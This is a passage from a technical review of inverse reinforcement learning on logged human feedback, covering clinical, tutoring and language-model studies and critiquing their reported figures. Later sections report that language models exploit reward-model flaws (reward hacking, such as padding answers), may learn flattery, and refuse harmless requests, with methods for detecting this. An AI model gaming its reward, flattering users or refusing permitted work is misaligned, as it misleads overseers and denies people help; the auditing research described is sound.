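| EDM | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| EM-EDM | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AHIRL | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| MIL | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| THEMES | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CCHAL | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Allowing for changing goals seems to help most on MIMIC-III. At CCHS and Mayo, even the best method is only moderately better than guessing.

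The comparison has several weaknesses. The cloning baseline was probably badly trained, because it scored at chance level where EDM, whose objective includes the cloning loss, reached 0.86. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In the tests of HALIDE, THEMES scored 0.73 at CCHS, which is higher than CCHAL's 0.69, and 0.85 on MIMIC-III instead of 0.94. The pseudocode for CCHAL also evaluates each round of training on the test data and returns the policy with the best score. If Islam obtained the reported results this way, they are too high.

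### Information missing from the record

People may also act on information that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL produces a reward that favours B and makes a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes. Under the soft-optimal model, B's advantage over A would be log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient. A policy that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

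EM-EDM could make a different mistake with the same record by fitting the decisions perfectly with two groups of doctors, one preferring A and the other B, even though all the doctors have the same goal. The log alone is not enough to tell whether behaviour varies because of different goals, hidden information or error.

A hospital record may look complete even though the doctor saw something at the bedside that it omits. By contrast, when a trajectory has a gap, such as a lost GPS signal, the analyst knows which part is missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) handles such gaps by computing the likelihood of the incomplete trajectories.

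Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the hidden information. They assume that the clinicians acted almost optimally and estimate how much must be missing for that to be true. Their method first fits an ordinary reward, r̄(x,a), to the recorded information x. It then freezes this reward and gives each trajectory n its own correction:

r(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μₖ) zₙ(k,a), with the sum running over reference points k

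The function κ is 1 at the reference point μₖ and falls towards 0 with distance from it, so each coefficient zₙ(k,a) raises or lowers the reward for one action in one kind of situation. The method looks for small coefficients that make the logged actions look optimal. The measure of missing information is the sum of their absolute values, averaged over trajectories.

In simulated navigation tasks, the measure was 1.2 when the method couldn't see one yes-or-no fact that determined the route, and 2.7 when it couldn't see two independent ones. The next tests used a simulator of brain-cancer treatment, with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. In MIMIC-IV, clinicians treated low blood pressure with fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid some of the recorded variables and checked whether the measure rose:

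| Data | Variables kept | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
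| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The measure rose when useful variables were hidden but hardly changed when only weak predictors were hidden. In the cancer simulator, the corrections were also largest around the months when ordinary IRL made most of its errors.

The match of about 90% in intensive care measures fit, not prediction, because the method chooses each trajectory's corrections using that trajectory's own actions. Benac and colleagues compare it with 50–60% for earlier methods, but those had no such corrections for individual patients. The 5.63 with every variable included may reflect bedside information, but habits, mistakes and chance would have the same effect. For example, if a doctor chose at random between two equally good drugs, the choice would also look like evidence of information missing from the record.

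A TAMER agent's own choices don't have this problem if the log stores everything the agent used to make them. But its teacher may still have reacted to something outside the recorded state, such as a child standing near the robot. The agent's learned behaviour would then reflect a concern that no reward based on the recorded state could express.

### Estimating how people would rate a new policy

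If the log includes people's ratings, an analyst can estimate how those people would rate an untried policy. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from the trajectories of other policies. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, study the case in which each trajectory has a single human score at the end.

A standard estimator weights each trajectory by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 at every step, the weight is 1.8 after one step and about 1,160 after 12. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the estimate.

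Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the final score into a reward for each step, so that the reward for an early step needs only the weight accumulated up to that step. A neural network computes the split. The discounted rewards should add up to the score, and situations that a model of the environment represents as similar should receive similar rewards. Standard estimators can then use these rewards.

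The network uses the whole trajectory to split the score, which may introduce bias. If it assigned the entire score to the first step, the estimator would correct only for the first action. The resulting estimate would be for someone who followed the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards.

Unlike IRL, which tries to recover a reward without any scores, this method starts with known scores and uses step rewards only to estimate an average. Those rewards don't have to match what the person valued at each step, but the method can assess only a policy that somebody has already designed. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the two problems by learning a reward from human preferences and then using it to estimate a new policy's total reward. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's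 rankings of logged answers to estimate how well another language model would match their preferences.

The first test involved four people with Parkinson's disease who had brain-stimulation implants. The policies adjusted the strength of the stimulation every two seconds. Half of the human score was the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest came from measurements of hand speed and tremor. For each patient, Gao and colleagues estimated the scores of six policies and compared the estimates with results from more than 100 minutes of clinical testing per policy. Splitting the score made the estimates more accurate and improved the ranking of the policies with all four estimators they tried.

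A programmed reward can also be a poor measure of what patients experience. Its correlation with the human score across the six policies was between −0.28 and −0.60, depending on the patient. Policies with a better programmed reward therefore tended to get worse human scores, although six policies are too few to be sure of the pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative signs to the programmed reward consisting of penalties while the human scores are positive, but a correlation doesn't depend on whether the numbers are above or below zero.

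The second test used 1,288 students of the probability tutor, with the improvement between two exams as the human score. The log covered four years, and the task was to evaluate the four policies used in the fifth. In this table, "last" means that the whole score counts at the last step, and regret measures how much worse the policy ranked first is than the best one:

| Estimator | Error, last | Error, split | Rank correlation, last | Rank correlation, split | Regret, last | Regret, split |
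|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DICE | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Splitting the score again improved the estimates and the ranking, but it led to a better choice of policy with only one of the four estimators, so the benefit for a school that has to pick one policy is unclear.

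### Checking a reward without trying the policy

Agreement with clinicians is weak evidence for a recovered reward, since the purely descriptive reward log π(a|s) agrees with them perfectly. Scoring by agreement also rewards a method for copying clinicians' mistakes and penalizes it for improving on their decisions. In one of Islam's cases from CCHS, the clinician began treatment 486 minutes after the patient arrived, while CCHAL recommended starting after 65. The dissertation presents the earlier start as a prompt response to warning signs, but the accuracy measure counts it as an error. The record can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped the patient or exposed them to unnecessary drugs.

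Off-policy evaluation is a more direct check because it compares a policy trained on the recovered reward with recorded outcomes. The log must cover the new policy's actions, and hidden information can bias this estimate too. In the blood-pressure example, suppose 90% of patients recover with the right treatment and 50% with the wrong one. Everyone who received B needed it, so the estimated recovery rate from giving B to all patients would be 90%. Only 75% of patients need B, so the true rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

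An analyst can also withhold the human ratings while inferring the reward, then test whether runs with a higher total reward received better ratings. The ratings in INFORM's buffer could be used for this. Refitting the reward while leaving out each recorded variable in turn would show how sensitive it is to missing information. The analyst could also test the reward by fitting it at one hospital and using it to predict decisions at another with different routines.

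If the risks are low, a cautious live trial is better than any of these checks. Islam ran one with 104 students, who made their own choices unless a policy overruled them. One group's policy was trained with EDM on the choices of 244 students. Another group's policy was trained with offline reinforcement learning on logs from 2,716 students, with exam improvement as the reward. A third group received formats without adaptive guidance.

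After adjusting for earlier scores, the EDM group did better on the final exam than the unguided group (p = 0.017) and the reinforcement-learning group (p = 0.048). These tests were one-sided, and the difference from the reinforcement-learning group would not be significant in a two-sided test. The EDM group also spent longer with the tutor than the reinforcement-learning group, which may explain part of the difference. The EDM policy overruled 28% of students' choices, compared with 67% for the reinforcement-learning policy. The trial is evidence that imitating students' choices can produce a useful tutor, but EDM infers no reward, so the trial doesn't test whether a method can recover students' goals.

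## Language models trained on human feedback

Chat assistants are also agents that people teach by judging their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry model. A language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Its stored outputs are trajectories, so an auditor can use IRL to try to recover the reward that training instilled. The auditor may want to do this because the developer hasn't published the reward model, or to check what the language model learned from it.

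### Text as a sequence of actions

*rePIRL* (2026) uses the standard mapping of text generation to a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The analyst therefore knows every transition exactly, even for tokens the model never chose, and doesn't need a world model. The double-sampling bias that GLADIUS corrects also doesn't arise.

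For language models, the coverage problem concerns prompts and answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. An analyst can write down any of them, but a stored log doesn't show how raters would have judged answers the model never gave.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a shortcut for analysts with access to the model's internals. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Analysts can treat the logits as Q-values and use IQ-Learn's formula to calculate a reward for every token without further training. But with γ = 1, these rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole answer plus a constant for the prompt, so they only describe the model's behaviour. The proof behind the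 method assumes that the training data were nearly optimal.

### Comparing a model before and after training

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, training maximises

E[R(x,y)] − β × (the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β), so

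R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

Suppose training lowers the probability of a rude answer from 40% to 10% and raises that of a polite answer from 60% to 90%. The polite answer's reward then exceeds the rude answer's by β × [log(0.9/0.6) − log(0.1/0.4)] = 1.79β. An auditor who doesn't know β can't tell how large this difference is in the original units.

Like a shaping potential, the constant c(x) can take any value for each prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the only remaining ambiguity if β is fixed and the analyst can compare all possible answers. The formula also assumes that training reached the best policy. If the developer stopped early, the ratio depends on both the reward and how far training got.

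### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested reward recovery on two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the known reward. No human raters took part in this stage, so the experiment tested recovery of a programmed reward.

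The recovery method treats non-toxic outputs from the trained model as expert behaviour and toxic outputs from the original model as poor behaviour. It uses the original model, kept fixed, to turn each text into a list of numbers, and fits one weight per number. If x is the non-toxic text's reward minus the toxic text's, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, though the experiments penalised negative x more heavily. The loss keeps falling as x grows, so the size of the recovered reward depends on when fitting stops.

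The recovered rewards matched human toxicity labels on 84% of test sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The appendix's more detailed breakdown implies lower figures, about 75% and 85%, perhaps because of a different cut-off.

Agreement with the known reward was much weaker. The reward recovered from the larger model classified only 72% of the test sentences the same way. A failed fit on the smaller model labeled every sentence non-toxic and still agreed with the known reward 64% of the time.

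The training data may explain why the recovered reward matched people better than it matched the classifier. Joselowitz and colleagues say they wanted to learn from "perfect demonstrations". They drew examples from a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences, the same numbers as in their human-labelled training set. The successful fits may therefore have used human labels instead of the trained model's outputs.

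They also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts. The last column uses rewards recovered after an RLHF run that had hardly changed the model's toxicity:

| Model | Before RLHF | Known reward | Recovered reward | Reward from failed RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
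| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the known one. The result for the larger model is uninformative because even the known reward barely reduced toxicity.

Fitting ran for 60 rounds and produced 60 reward functions. Eight of them classified text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but some gave large positive numbers to harmless text and others gave large negative numbers to toxic text. These differences came from the fitting, because a single classifier had supplied the training reward. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see the variety as a strength that reflects differences in human preferences.

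### A distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again using a toxicity classifier as the main known reward. For each prompt, they generated one continuation of about 20 tokens before RLHF and one after it.

The reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Each weight starts with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The method updates these distributions using the Bradley-Terry model, treating the continuation from the trained model as the preferred one. It divides the data into five rounds and uses the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The method assumes that the reward depends only on the continuation, which removes the unknown c(x).

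For Llama models, the average reward ranked the trained model's continuation higher 75% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 77% with 8 billion. In a second test, with helpfulness as the goal, the figure was about 73% for both sizes.

Bou and colleagues report that the five rounds greatly reduced the ambiguity. The logarithm of the distribution's overall spread, calculated by adding up the log variances of all the weights, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions in the 1-billion-parameter model's internal representation, the typical standard deviation fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80. Accuracy was 76% with one round and 75% with five. A narrower distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward.

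Retraining the model with the inferred rewards gave better evidence of their quality. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as with the known reward. A reward can therefore separate existing texts fairly well and still fail when a model is trained to produce new texts that score highly.

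The distribution can also flag texts for which the reward is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features almost by construction.

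### Learning more from difficult pairs

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its failure-aware method adds a correction to the reward and requires a larger gap, or a more confident choice, on these pairs. One version finds difficult pairs from the reward gaps alone. The other also uses toxicity labels, which an auditor investigating an unknown goal wouldn't have.

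They used 20,000 pairs for each of several models with 135 million to 410 million parameters. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. STARC measures the distance from the known reward after removing differences in scale and level, so 0 is a perfect match:

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
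| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier but the furthest from the known reward. The paper's text incorrectly gives its distance as the smallest. An auditor who could measure only classification accuracy would choose the least faithful of the three rewards.

When Patel and colleagues retrained a 360-million-parameter model, toxicity fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard one and 4% with the known reward. They also prove that stricter requirements on difficult pairs leave fewer possible rewards. But if the trained model gave the worse answer in one of those pairs, the stricter requirement could exclude the true reward.

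### Finding exploited flaws in a reward

Language models can exploit flaws in a reward model, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may pad its answers because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores. IR³ looks for reward hacking by training a separate reward network to distinguish the RLHF model's answer from four answers by the original model. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the reward into a sum of features that people can interpret, such as repetition or unnecessary warnings.

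Beigi and colleagues tested reward recovery with five known reward models, some of which were trained on human preferences. They used 50,000 sets of answers and a language model with 7 billion parameters. The recovered and known rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. This is much stronger evidence of recovery than the toxicity studies provide.

IR³ finds the features responsible for hacking by comparing each feature's contribution on known hacked answers with its usual contribution. In one test, penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. However, the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at discovering a new one.

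*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, which makes the reward interpretable from the start by restricting it to eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic. In one test, the learned reward distinguished answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from those by a weaker model, with AUCs of 0.83 for answers written for adults and 0.91 for those written for children. But when the reward was used to choose the best of 16 answers by the weaker model, the chosen answer beat a randomly selected alternative only 58% of the time, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar. Some of the features that distinguish the two models may also have little to do with quality. Because the models differ in more than their RLHF, the learned reward is not an estimate of the one OpenAI used.

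### Goals outside the sampled prompts

A recovered reward describes how a model behaves on the sampled prompts. It may differ from what the raters wanted, because the reward model can misrepresent their judgements and the language model can learn something other than what the reward model scores highly. For instance, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the recovered reward may favour flattery even though they wanted accurate advice.

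The model may also behave differently on other prompts. If it behaves badly on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 prompts has an 82% chance of missing that behaviour. In that case, neither a larger reward network nor more answers to the same prompts would reveal it. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating the feasible set of rewards and using it to bound the risk of harmful actions.

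In principle, an auditor could identify a model's goal by designing new situations and watching what the model does in them, but this requires conditions that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes as unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. The auditor must observe everything relevant, and the agent must optimise its goal perfectly and pursue it equally well in every new environment.

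The tests that compared a recovered reward with a known one used models of at most 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open 2025 model that Wiliński and colleagues used to write demonstrations, has about 670 billion. Leading companies generally don't publish their models' sizes. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can recover the training reward of a current leading model. Tasks with many steps would be harder still than the short answers in most of these tests.

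### The inverse alignment problem

If the raters' comparisons are still available, an analyst can use them instead of relying on the model's behaviour. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, define the inverse alignment problem as finding the best reward model for a fixed language model and a fixed log of comparisons. A large log mixes answers from many sources, so a reward model trained on all of it may score the current model's answers imprecisely.

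Their method has four steps:

1. Freeze the language model and generate answers to the logged prompts.
2. Measure how similar in style each answer is to the preferred and rejected answers in the log.
3. Select the 2,000 most relevant comparisons from about 75,000 and refit the reward model on them.
4. Train the language model with the new reward model, then repeat.

They tried four selection rules on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. Another language model judged which answers were more helpful. The table shows win rates against ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on either 2,000 random comparisons or 75,000:

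| Select pairs whose similar answer is | Against 2,000, round 1 | Against 2,000, round 2 | Against 75,000, round 1 | Against 75,000, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both preferred and rejected | 54% | 55% | 38% | 41% |
| Preferred in half, rejected in half | 50% | 53% | 36% | 55% |
| Rejected | 53% | 57% | 37% | 55% |
| Preferred | 56% | 59% | 40% | 41% |

Selecting relevant comparisons seems to help, but the evidence is weak. By the second round, the method had used up to 4,000 comparisons, twice as many as the smaller baseline. The rule that did best against the smaller baseline was one of the two that still lost to the larger baseline. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that two rounds on one small model are too few to establish the benefit.

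This method learns its reward from human comparisons, unlike IRL, and uses the model's behaviour only to decide which comparisons matter. A robot's teacher could do the same by comparing stored runs that resemble the robot's current behaviour. However, the refitted reward may become less accurate for behaviour the robot hasn't tried yet.

### Feedback in users' conversations

Logs of ordinary conversations contain evaluative feedback too. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. About 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Knox and Stone found the opposite bias, towards praise, in people training agents.

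To build a reward model, Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort users' reactions by level of satisfaction. They discarded the neutral reactions, which left 186,000 examples, and trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to predict the level. The larger model scored 70% on a test designed to penalise a preference for superficial style, compared with 63% for the best conventional reward model they tried. On the more general RewardBench, it scored 86%, below the best conventional model's 95%.

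Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so some good refusals are mislabelled as bad responses. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 such cases, but without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90% to 29%. Its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%, because it had learned to score refusals low in general.

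*The Verification Horizon* (2026) handles unfair complaints in logs from coding assistants by having a language model label both the user's reaction and whether it was reasonable. If a user repeats a request in different words, the method treats this as a sign that the assistant misunderstood. Silence is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples. A user who doesn't react may have disliked the answer or may have finished.

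*UPSHIFT* (2026) tries to infer individual users' preferences from their corrections. It assumes that, on average, people intervene to make the next answer more satisfying to them. The assumption can fail in a particular conversation if the model misunderstands the correction, the user moves on to the next part of the task, or the user's goal changes.
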